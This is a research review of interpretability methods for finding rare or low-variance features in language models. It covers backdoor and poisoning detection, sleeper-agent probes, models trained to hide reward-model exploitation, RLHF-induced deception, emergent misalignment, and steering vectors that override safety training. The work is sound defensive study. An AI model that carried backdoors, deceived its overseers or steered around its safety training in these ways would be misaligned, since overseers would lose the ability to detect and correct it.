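A good reconstruction score doesn't show that more training text would leave an SAE's latents unchanged, because reconstruction quality can level off long before the latents stop changing. It is less clear why the latents changed. Ghosh and colleagues report keeping the number of training steps fixed, but also using each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. Both can't be true, since 5 million activations would last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for 244,000. If the smaller runs were that short, the 5-million run would have ended before the sparsity penalty reached full strength, which took 5,000 steps. The SAEs may then have differed because of shorter training rather than less varied data.

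In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) followed three runs of a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, from 50 million tokens to a billion. They called a latent stable if it had a close match in both other runs and unstable if it had no close match in either. Among the latents in these two groups, the stable share rose from 15% to 76%. But all three runs used the same text in the same order, and training steps and tokens both rose twentyfold.

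Training on more text did not make latents more stable under every setting. After a billion tokens, 64% of all latents were stable when 64 could be active at once, but only 3% were stable when 256 could be active. Most latents in the second SAE never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

Lim and colleagues found that firing rate was a weak predictor of stability. It ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 61% of the time in Pythia-70m, and no more often than chance in GPT-2 small. They left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million, which excludes everything in the first two rows of Song and colleagues' table, where agreement was lowest. This may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Contrary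 to Lim and colleagues' expectation, isolated latents were less stable than crowded ones. An isolated latent may be an accident of the starting weights, but it could also represent an unusual feature that only some runs find.

Neither study tracked a known rare feature to measure how much data an SAE needs before it learns a latent for it, and neither separated the effect of new text from that of additional training. Training one SAE on a billion different tokens and another on 50 million tokens repeated twenty times could separate these effects. If only the first SAE learned the feature, the second would have been limited by its smaller amount of distinct text. If neither did, but an SAE with more latents learned it from the same billion tokens, the limit would have been the number of latents.

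## Interventions: how much the output depends on low-variance directions

Leaving a direction out of an analysis does no harm if the network's output never depends on it. The most direct way to check whether the output depends on low-variance directions is to delete them from the activations and see how well the network still works.

Salfati projected GPT-2's activations at blocks 3 to 8 onto their top principal components, which removes the lower-variance directions. This raised perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 47 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 47 tokens. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations from Salfati's figures.

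| Components kept | Variance discarded | Perplexity | Added loss per token (nats) | Discarded share of the variance outside the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 0% | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| 256 | about 0.1% | 145 | 1.1 | about 1% |
| 64 | about 1% | 524 | 2.4 | about 10% |
| 8 | about 5% | 3,441 | 4.3 | about 50% |

The percentages of discarded variance are misleadingly small because two of the 768 components hold 90% of the variance after block 3, probably as a result of massive activations. Keeping eight components discards only 5% of the total variance but about half of the variance outside those two, so the severe damage to the predictions is unsurprising. The result for 256 components is more informative because the other 512 hold only about a thousandth of the total variance, yet deleting them tripled the perplexity.

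GPT-2 therefore depends on its low-variance directions as a group, but we can't tell from this whether it depends heavily on any one of them. If the damage were spread evenly, each of the 512 directions would account for about 0.002 nats, but a handful could cause nearly all of it. The errors may also have compounded from block to block. When Salfati replaced five blocks with linear approximations, the approximations became less accurate with each replacement.

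Braun and colleagues tested individual top-ranked components. Before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, they replaced the projection on the first component with its value from another text, at every position except the first. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, less than for any other component in the top 30. The component ranks first because of huge outliers at the first position, and its value at other positions has little effect on the output.

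### Predictive directions in Mistral

In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 directions with the highest variance to the 128 that best predicted the final block's output from block 15's output. Salfati identified the predictive set with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, whose projections correlate as strongly as possible. The two sets overlapped by 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by 3.1%, so high variance is almost no help in identifying the predictive directions.

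The sample of 8,192 tokens is too small for this comparison. CCA fits 4,096 weights on each side, as many in total as there are tokens, so it can find near-perfect correlations between unrelated data. According to a formula Kenneth Wachter derived in 1980, the top 128 pairs would all have correlations above 0.998 in pure noise. Salfati added a ridge penalty, which lowers these chance correlations by an amount that depends on the scale of the activations. But if the CCA directions were still mostly noise, they would also overlap with the high-variance directions by about 3%.

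Salfati also reports that the CCA directions predicted the final block better, with an R² 23% higher than that of the principal components. However, the paper describes its held-out text as a set for measuring perplexity, so this comparison may have used the same tokens as the fit. It is also a correlation between two layers, not an intervention. The GPT-2 experiment is much less exposed to sampling noise because its 8,192 tokens amount to more than ten per dimension.

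Salfati works at fraQtl AI Research, a compression company, and recommends quantization, which stores every number at lower precision, over discarding directions. A finding that no direction is safe to discard supports that recommendation. The perplexities come from 16 samples of a single dataset, so an independent replication would be valuable, and it would take little compute.

### Why sensitivity can look uniform

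Salfati explains the results with the rule that importance is variance times sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added noise along each principal component of GPT-2's activations, using a standard deviation of 1% of the activation's length for each component. The effect was about the same for all 768 components. Salfati concludes that importance must be spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard.

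If the output is equally sensitive to all directions, then a direction's importance is proportional to its variance, and PCA ranks directions correctly. Discarding the low-variance directions could still do some damage, because even a thousandth of a very large total effect may be large.

Salfati's measurement may have understated the effect, because it averaged the change in log-probability over tokens, so increases and decreases could cancel. But even a perfect measurement along principal components can miss very sensitive directions. Suppose the output is extremely sensitive along ten directions that have no relation to the principal components. Each component then contains a small part of all ten, so every component appears about equally sensitive. Finding such directions requires searching directly for the ones to which the output is most sensitive.

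### Directions of high curvature

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) searched for sensitive directions in three language models with seven to eight billion parameters. They added a steering vector to the activations at one layer and measured the loss on a target word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The loss is higher when the model gives that word a lower probability. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss curves most along the Hessian's top eigenvectors, which they call sharp directions, so small changes to the steering vector along these directions can have large effects.

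The study compared the top 15 sharp (high-curvature) directions with the top 15 principal components at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B on the sentiment task. When the closest directions in the two subspaces were paired, their average cosine was 0.077. By a rough calculation, two random subspaces of this size would give about 0.055. High variance and high curvature therefore seem nearly unrelated in that layer, although this was only one of the study's 36 combinations of model, task and layer.

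A direction unrelated to the principal components has, on average, the mean variance over all directions. When a few components have very large variance, that mean is far above the variance of most components. So neither this comparison nor Salfati's shows that the most sensitive directions are the ones with the least variance.

High sensitivity also doesn't mean that a direction carries the behaviour of interest. Azizi and colleagues studied ordinary steering vectors, each the difference between mean activations on examples with and without a behaviour. Only 1–5% of a vector's squared length lay along the sharp directions, those to which the output is most sensitive. Steering along this part alone moved the first word of the answer the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp part held 2.6% of the squared length but caused nearly all of the change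 in next-token predictions.

Removing the sharp part of the steering vectors made them work better. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. A vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this rate to 36–44%, but the same vector without its sharp part raised it to 88–98%. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the sharp directions act as noise. These directions affect the output strongly, but they disrupt the behaviour whether the steering is positive or negative.

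Each Hessian was estimated from 12 prompts. The sharp directions had similar effects on 100 other prompts, so they are not specific to those 12. But the estimate can easily miss directions that matter only in some contexts. If a direction affects the output in only 1% of contexts, there is an 89% chance that none of the 12 prompts is such a context.

### Refusal in three models

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) tested whether directions with larger singular values also have larger causal effects. For each of 200 harmful prompts, Nakamura subtracted a base model's activation from that of the version trained to be a safe assistant, using the same chat formatting for both. The singular vectors of the resulting matrix are directions ordered by how far the training moved the activations along them. Nakamura then deleted the top directions from a band of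 middle layers and counted how many of 100 other harmful prompts the model still refused.

| Top directions deleted | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 3% | 95% |

In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the first direction alone eliminated almost all refusals, so the two orders agree. They seem to differ in Llama, where deleting only the second direction left refusals at 99%, while deleting only the third, fourth or fifth left them at 94%. Nakamura cites the second direction's lack of effect as evidence that the orders differ, but with 100 prompts, 99% and 94% are not reliably different.

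The cumulative results are better evidence. In Llama, deleting the first ten directions lowered refusals by 31 percentage points, and deleting the next ten lowered them by another 56. Deleting five directions did less damage than deleting three, so the effects aren't additive. Perhaps the lower-ranked directions are backups that matter only once the others are deleted.

Twenty directions out of 4,096, all near the top of the ranking, account for nearly all of Llama's refusals, so an analyst who kept the top 50 would have missed very little. The singular values measure how far training moved the activations, not how much the activations vary between inputs.

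Some of the disorder in Llama could be estimation error. With 200 samples in 4,096 dimensions, the simple spiked model predicts that a direction needs about 23 times the background variance to reach an overlap of 0.5. Nakamura found that the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the shift was stable under resampling, but this doesn't show that the directions themselves were stable.

### Effects that never occur in normal operation

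An intervention can also produce an effect that the network never produces on its own. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The second value is always zero, so it has no variance, yet the output is more sensitive to it than to either of the others. A search for directions with low variance and high sensitivity would rank it first, even though it is dormant, meaning that the network does not use it.

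Swapping activations between two real inputs can activate the dormant direction. For example, with inputs 1 and 5, we can replace the first run's projection onto the diagonal between the first two hidden values with the second run's projection. The first run's hidden values then change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and its output becomes 5, the same as for the second input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model reads an unfinished sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice, and has to complete it with the name that occurs only once. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in the activations of a feed-forward layer's 3,072 hidden units. The layer's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space cannot affect it. Swapping activations along the DAS direction reduced the model's preference for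 the correct name by 47%. The reduction fell to 14% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, and swapping the whole layer's activations did not reduce the preference.

In the residual stream, the same procedure found a direction that kept much more of its effect after the same removal. It reduced the preference by 141% before the removal, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name, and by 128% afterward.

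Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard the feed-forward swap as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component may be responsible for only part of a signal, and that three such components together would change the answer.

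The more important criticism is of the removal test. In the three-value network, everyone agrees that the third value carries the signal. But much of the third axis lies in the plane of changes that don't affect the output, such as raising the third value by 2 while lowering the second by 1. Once this part is removed, a swap along the remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction. Wu and colleagues recommend studying how activations vary across real inputs, without requiring this variation to avoid directions that have no effect.

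Keeping interventions within the natural range is sensible, but the range needs a definition. The correct swap gives every hidden value a number it takes on some real input, whereas the misleading swap changes a value that is zero on every real input. Requiring only that the projection be copied from a real input is too loose, because it allows both swaps. Requiring that a real input produce the whole activation is too strict, because it also rules out (1, 0, 5), the result of the correct swap.

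In practice, one can therefore check an intervention by splitting the change into components and measuring each in standard deviations of the natural activations. In the two-direction example, moving the activation by 0.1 along B passes because the projection on B naturally varies by that much, while any movement along a dormant direction fails. In a real network, the result depends on which directions are used to split the change, so a poor choice makes the check unreliable.

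Whether a direction looks dormant also depends on the sample. A feature that occurs on one token in ten thousand has a 44% chance of being absent from a sample of 8,192 tokens. If it were absent, its direction would look dormant even if the network relies on that direction whenever the feature appears.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

If a network's output were more sensitive to changes along feature directions than along other directions, researchers could find features by measuring sensitivity instead of variance. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported early evidence of this difference in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They moved activations of GPT-2 small towards activations from unrelated texts. The difference between two such activations should be a combination of features. For comparison, they also moved activations towards random vectors with the same mean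 and covariance as real activations. The output barely changed at first in both cases, but it started to change sooner when the target was a real activation.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in this comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Moving towards a target also means moving away from the starting activation, and removing what was already there has a large effect of its own. They avoided this by using the difference between two other activations as the direction. With this change, directions made from real activations had almost the same effect over about two million tokens as directions made from random vectors with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in its result.

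*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports further evidence that GPT-2 is more sensitive to perturbations towards activations it generates itself than to perturbations in random directions. The non-random perturbations also move towards a target, so the same flaw could affect them.

In the corrected experiment, random directions with matching covariance, which lie mostly along high-variance directions, changed the output more than completely random directions of the same length. At layer 6, the output was therefore more sensitive, on average, to changes along directions in which the activations vary more. This seems to conflict with Quemy's finding that the eight highest-variance directions have less effect than random ones. Both results could be true if the most sensitive directions rank somewhat below the top eight in variance, but neither experiment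 tested that.

If small changes along a low-variance direction have almost no effect, a large step can make the direction look important even though the small movements that occur naturally barely affect the output. To learn whether a network uses such a direction, researchers should test steps of the size that real inputs produce.

### Dictionaries trained on the output

The remaining methods search for directions by their effect rather than their variance. End-to-end SAEs keep the sparsity penalty but replace reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the network's original output and its output when the SAE's reconstruction is inserted. Capturing a direction that does not affect the output therefore does not reduce this divergence, however much the direction varies.

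Braun and colleagues compared SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that degraded the model's predictions about equally. The ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token, while the end-to-end SAE needed 28. At layer 10, the ordinary SAE had 593 latents in a cluster pointing partly away from the first principal component, whose value hardly affects the output after the first position. A variant of the end-to-end SAE had two latents in that region.

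The end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary SAE and needed more text. The ordinary SAE barely improved beyond 200,000 training texts, while the end-to-end SAE was still improving at 800,000. The end-to-end SAE's latents also differed considerably between random seeds, and the activations in later layers no longer resembled those of the original network. An end-to-end SAE can apparently produce the right output through a pathway the network does not normally use, which is also the problem with dormant directions.

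The variant reduces this problem by also penalising squared error in the later layers' activations. Its latents were consistent between runs, and it needed 37 active latents to do slightly less damage to the predictions. But this penalty again gives more weight to whatever varies most, now in the later layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may lead the SAE to learn less important features.

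Lee and Heimersheim found that, for steps of equal length, the latent directions from a purely end-to-end SAE changed the output less than those from an ordinary SAE with a similar number of active latents. This does not contradict the results of Braun and colleagues, because training rewards a latent for its effect at the values it actually takes, whereas Lee and Heimersheim tested latents in texts where they were inactive.

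End-to-end SAEs can still miss rare features, because the KL divergence is averaged over the training text. If a feature is present on one token in a million, and omitting it raises the divergence on that token by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.000005 nats. The SAEs in this comparison added 0.12 to 0.15 nats to the model's loss, so an end-to-end SAE could leave out thousands of such features without a noticeable change in its score.

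### Gradients

A gradient gives the direction in which a quantity changes fastest. In the task with the two names, earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient of these heads' preference between the two names with respect to the residual stream. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 112%, and by 106% after they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output.

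The gradient calculation doesn't use variance, so it could have found a direction with very little variance. DAS found a stronger direction, which changed the answer in 75% of cases compared with 45% for the gradient direction, but DAS had to be trained on the model's outputs after swaps. The gradient approach worked partly because the step from the residual stream to the attention scores is almost linear, so one direction works for all inputs. It also required knowing which heads to look at, and researchers searching for an unknown behaviour don't know that.

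The Hessian of Azizi and colleagues requires only a target word, so nobody has to identify the relevant heads. However, its top directions are those to which the output is most sensitive for any reason, and in their experiments these mostly disrupted the behaviour. Both methods also describe only the contexts in which somebody computed the derivatives. Detecting a direction that matters in one context out of ten thousand would require derivatives from about ten thousand contexts, unless one already knew which contexts to check.

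### Searching for steering vectors

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for vectors that change a model's behaviour without choosing a target behaviour in advance. They add a vector of fixed length at an early layer and use gradient descent to maximise the change in activations at a later layer. A single prompt can be enough. Some of the resulting vectors overrode a model's safety training, and others triggered backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model to appear only on a particular signal.

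If the signal that triggers the backdoor never occurs in the recorded text, the activations may never move along the backdoor's direction, and a search by variance would then miss it, however much of that text it used. Mack and Turner's method can find such a direction because it can move the activations where ordinary inputs do not take them.

The same freedom produces false positives. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) describes starting from one vector found by this method and generating hundreds of others, orthogonal to it and to each other, that have very similar effects on the model. The network probably doesn't have 800 separate directions for writing code. The vectors might all push slightly along one shared direction, but their components along it would typically be small. For 800 orthogonal vectors, the average squared cosine with any single direction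 is at most 1/800, so a typical cosine could not exceed about 0.035. A long enough vector could still have an effect through such a small component. Whether or not the vectors work this way, successful steering does not identify the direction that the network uses.

*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* reports training 20 small sets of additional weights to change the behaviour of Qwen1.5-14b-instruct, without specifying how it should change. Five of the 20 corresponded to a single steering vector with an interpretable effect.

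Candidates from a steering search are useful even if most are wrong, because checking a known direction takes far less data than finding an unknown one. In 4,096 dimensions, PCA needs 410 billion tokens to detect a feature present on one token in a million with a strength of 10. With a good estimate of the direction, three million tokens give a 95% chance of seeing the feature at least once, and it would stand out clearly. If nothing shows up, the direction could be dormant, or the feature could be rarer than one token in a million. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, it may never be possible to distinguish these cases using ordinary text.

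## Safety-relevant features: what the methods found and missed

Backdoors are the closest practical test of the spiked model. An attacker adds poisoned examples, each containing a hidden signal called a trigger, to a network's training data. The network learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. Among the activations for one label, the clean examples form the background and the trigger is a rare feature. Its firing rate is the share of those examples that are poisoned, and its strength is the distance between the average poisoned activation and the average clean one. Researchers who plant a backdoor know which examples a search should find, so they can count the ones it misses.

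### When PCA finds poisoned images

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) use the first principal component to look for poisoned images. They train a network on the suspect data and run PCA on one layer's activations for all images with the same label. Then they discard the images with the largest squared projections on the first component and train a new network on the rest.

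Their theorem gives a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. If the squared distance between the two means is at least 6σ²/ε, some cutoff on the first component puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. With σ² = 1 and a distance of a, the poisoned examples add a variance of ε(1 − ε)a², so the condition requires a spike strength β of at least about 6.

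Under the spiked model, with 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images in 4,096 dimensions and a uniform background, PCA begins to detect the poisoned group at a distance of 4.4 standard deviations, whereas the theorem requires 11.2. (Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.) The theorem's threshold is higher because it covers any distribution with bounded variance, and because it applies to sorting individual images, which is harder than detecting a direction. The theorem also measures distance relative to the spread along the most variable direction in the data, so the required distance is no smaller when a trigger lies along a direction where clean images hardly vary.

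Sample size does not appear in this condition, so more data can't relax it. If one example in 10,000 is poisoned, the means must be 245 standard deviations apart. The finite-sample version of the theorem requires a squared distance of 10σ²/ε and on the order of d·log(n)/ε examples. With 4,096 dimensions and 250 poisoned images for every 5,000 clean ones, it requires about 1.2 million examples, ignoring constants.

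Tran and colleagues tested their method for removing poisoned training images on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In 33 of 36 tests on their main network, at most ten poisoned images remained after the removal step. The retrained networks responded to the trigger at close to the rate of a network that had never encountered it.

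The paper reports enough statistics to estimate the size of the spike for two of the attacks. If each attack used 500 poisoned images, the added variance was about 384 for the activations labelled "bird" and 539 for those labelled "cat". The largest variance among the clean activations was 285 for birds and 207 for cats. The added variance exceeded the largest clean variance in both attacks, but it fell short of the theorem's condition by a factor of about four for birds and two for cats. With 250 poisoned images at the same distance, the added variance would fall to about 211 for birds, which is below the largest clean variance, and to 296 for cats, which is above it. In the tests with 250 images, the method missed 57 of the images labelled "bird" and 24 of those labelled "cat".

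Ordinary variation among clean images seems to limit PCA here by competing with the trigger's signal. The network makes the trigger easier to detect, because training amplifies a signal that reliably predicts the label. When Tran and colleagues applied the same procedure directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

### When PCA finds almost nothing

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with other attacks and fewer poisoned images. In one attack, PCA found all 250 poisoned images. With 125 it found one, and with 62 it found none, although the backdoor still worked 84–86% of the time in networks trained without a defence.

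The PCA defence discarded about 188 of the 5,125 images, but only one of those was poisoned. A random choice of 188 would have included four or five poisoned images. In another attack with 125 poisoned images, the defence raised the backdoor's success rate from 63% to 83% because it removed mostly clean images.

Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to the uneven variance of clean activations. The direction that separates the poisoned images often has much less variance than the top principal components, so PCA ranks it too low. They propose whitening the activations, but this requires the covariance of the clean activations, and nobody knows which images are clean.

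SPECTRE first projects the activations onto their top k principal components, choosing k automatically. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust method, designed to limit how much a small share of corrupted examples can distort the result, and uses these estimates to whiten the activations. It scores each image by its squared length in the whitened space, giving extra weight to directions where the variance is still unusually large.

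The table shows how many poisoned images the procedure found with and without whitening. All three versions used the same scoring and choice of k.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Periodic | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Periodic, two triggers | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
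| Label-consistent | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Robust whitening let the search find nearly every poisoned image in the same data where the unwhitened version had found none. The sample was therefore large enough, and the unwhitened search failed because it ranked directions by raw variance.

Whitening with the ordinary covariance is less reliable because it also removes the extra variance that the poisoned images add. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that the first principal component then points in an arbitrary direction. The length of each whitened activation can still help identify some poisoned images, which may be why this version did not fail completely.

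SPECTRE searches only the top k components by variance. In the experiments that varied k, Hayase and colleagues tried at most about 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. If the trigger's direction lies almost entirely outside the top k components, the projection removes it before whitening starts. In a test with only 31 poisoned images, the method needed at least 85 components, but in another test it began to fail above 55 components, where the clean data no longer behaved like a normal distribution. With k fixed at 100, SPECTRE found 87% of the poisoned images on average but only 4% in the worst case, compared with 98% on average and 87% at worst when k was chosen automatically.

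The "low-variance" directions in these experiments have low variance only compared with the few largest. Directions in the bottom half of the spectrum remain untested, and a shortage of samples would matter there. The guarantee for the robust estimate requires on the order of k²/ε² examples, which is about 17 million for 100 components and 125 poisoned images. SPECTRE did well with 5,125 examples, but the theory does not explain how far that success generalizes.

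### Poisoned code

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked how many principal components the search should use when the poisoned examples are computer programs. They tested three trigger types in models that summarise Python functions, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data poisoned. Against each of the nine attacks, they tried 28 versions of the defence, using between 1 and 50 components, and measured how often the backdoor still worked after retraining.

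When the trigger was in 1% of the examples, the backdoor still worked 98% of the time if the defence used one to three components, but only 11% of the time if it used ten or more. The variance formula predicts this difference. A trigger in 1% of the examples adds about a ninth as much variance as an equally strong trigger in 10%, so its direction ranks lower and a search that stops after three components misses it. Checking more components of the same data solved most of the problem, so sample size was not the main limit.

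At the higher rates, Le and colleagues found that fewer components worked better, but the evidence is weak and most versions of the defence failed. At 5%, the backdoor's average success rate was 76% with few components and 82% with many, with confidence intervals extending more than ten points either way. At 10%, the success rates were 90% and 92%.

The best of the 28 versions for each attack looks much more effective, but choosing it after seeing the results exaggerates what a defender could achieve, because the defender knows neither the trigger nor the poisoned share. For one attack at 5%, the best version cut the success rate to 4%, whereas the setting used in earlier studies left it at 100%.

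The number of poisoned examples found is also a poor guide to whether the defence worked. A search can find most of them and still leave enough for the network to learn the backdoor. Across all settings, the number found had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success, compared with 0.76 for the share of clean examples in the remaining data.

A smaller test used a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 components instead of 10 halved the success rate for two triggers, but the third still worked every time. The results don't show whether the third trigger's direction ranked below the top 50 or the model represented that trigger in some other way.

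### Searching for what a model knows

A search for what a language model believes is harder to check than a search for a backdoor. With a backdoor, a defender can retrain the network and check whether the trigger still works, but nobody has a list of the model's beliefs to compare against. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the direction that represents truth without labeling any statements as true or false.

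Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions. It writes each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the activations x⁺ and x⁻. It subtracts the average of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability p of being true, and training minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

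The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, most with 600 training and 400 test questions and about nine ways of phrasing each. On the five models that had not already trained on most of the datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after correcting for any preference for one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80% to 71%, CCS stayed above 80%.

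The truth-related direction was fairly easy to find. PCA on the differences between x⁺ and x⁻ reached 70.1% accuracy using only the first component, and CCS often did well with only a few questions. Both results suggest that the direction had high variance in this set of differences. The question design contributed to this, since the paired texts differ only in the answer.

### The most prominent feature wins

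Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimise the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss without tracking truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal, a probe could output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the loss would be zero, its lowest possible value.

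The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can produce these outputs, but with few questions it usually can. At one phrasing per question, 600 questions give 1,200 activations, and a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit about 8,000 random labels. A larger set of questions would rule out such accidental solutions, but not other properties that the model really represents along a direction, which are the more serious problem.

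Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each movie-review prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, PCA and clustering then predicted the word but were no better than chance at telling whether the review was positive. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the word perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction could simply register whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice in the prompt, so it may not represent anybody's beliefs.

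The activations still encoded the review's sentiment. In a plot of the first three principal components, they formed large groups by Alice's opinion, with smaller groups inside them by sentiment. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments. The unsupervised methods therefore failed to identify sentiment, and more reviews of the same kind would have given the same answer with more confidence.

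The effect was weaker when the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, by saying that she always answers wrongly when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers on those texts, but PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic. Smaller changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. On a set of questions designed to expose common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate, although the correct answers had not changed.

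CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA does not use logical consistency, so the consistency requirement in CCS seems to contribute little, and CCS mostly finds whatever varies most between the paired texts. If a model represents both its own assessment and the user's likely opinion, nothing in either method favours the model's own assessment.

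### Behaviours that researchers trained in

The best-known success in detecting a hidden behaviour in a language model involves sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. In 2024, Anthropic researchers looked for a direction that predicts when such a model is about to misbehave. They built linear probes from the difference in the model's activations between general pairs of texts, such as one in which the model admits to doing something dangerous and one in which it denies it. They did not use the trigger or any examples of the bad behaviour.

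These probes had AUCs above 0.99. They worked for several base models, triggers and training methods, and for behaviours as different as writing insecure code and insulting the user. Anthropic attributes this to how prominent the feature is, since the activations clearly separate prompts that lead to misbehaviour from those that don't.

The labelled-sample formula suggests that, in 4,096 dimensions with a uniform background, a probe made from one positive and one negative example reaches an AUC of 0.99 only if the feature shifts the activation by about 17 standard deviations. The required shift is larger if the text pair captures only part of the relevant difference, and smaller if the probe averages over many pairs. In either case, the result concerns a feature that is easy to detect, far from any detection limit.

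Success at detecting planted deception may not carry over to deception that nobody planted. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studies models that become better at persuading people of wrong answers as a side effect of training on human approval. According to a discussion of the paper, simple probes do not generalise to this unintended deception. The deception direction might be weaker in these models, or it might be a different direction. If training has led a model to represent its wrong answers as true, there would be no such direction to find.

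In a 2025 experiment that came closer to a real audit, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using tools that included SAEs and searches of the training data. The fourth failed, but it could only converse with the model and had no access to its activations or training data, so its failure isn't evidence of a statistical limit. The successes don't clearly show what can be detected from activations either, because a team could identify the problem by finding the many training documents that described the biases.

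OpenAI researchers used an SAE in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. They compared the activity of the SAE's latents before and after fine-tuning and found several related to personas, including one for a toxic character. Steering the model along that latent's direction made misaligned answers more or less common, depending on the sign of the steering.

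The comparison and the steering make this stronger evidence than a correlation. But the researchers already knew that the model had changed and roughly when, so they could look for the latents whose activity had risen most. That is much easier than searching a single model for an unspecified problem. The method would also miss any change along a direction that the SAE had no latent for.

### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

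If researchers can label examples of a property, they can compare an SAE's latents directly with a linear probe on the same activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison for harmful intent in users' requests. They were mainly interested in requests unlike those in the training data, where a latent that captures the concept itself might be more robust than a probe that has learned superficial clues. The SAEs did worse than the linear probes, and the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

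A good linear probe shows that the activations contain the information and that there are enough labels to find it. The SAE must therefore have lost some of the information, which more labels would not restore, or spread it over latents that are hard to combine. The likely cause is the reconstruction objective or a dictionary that divides the concept badly.

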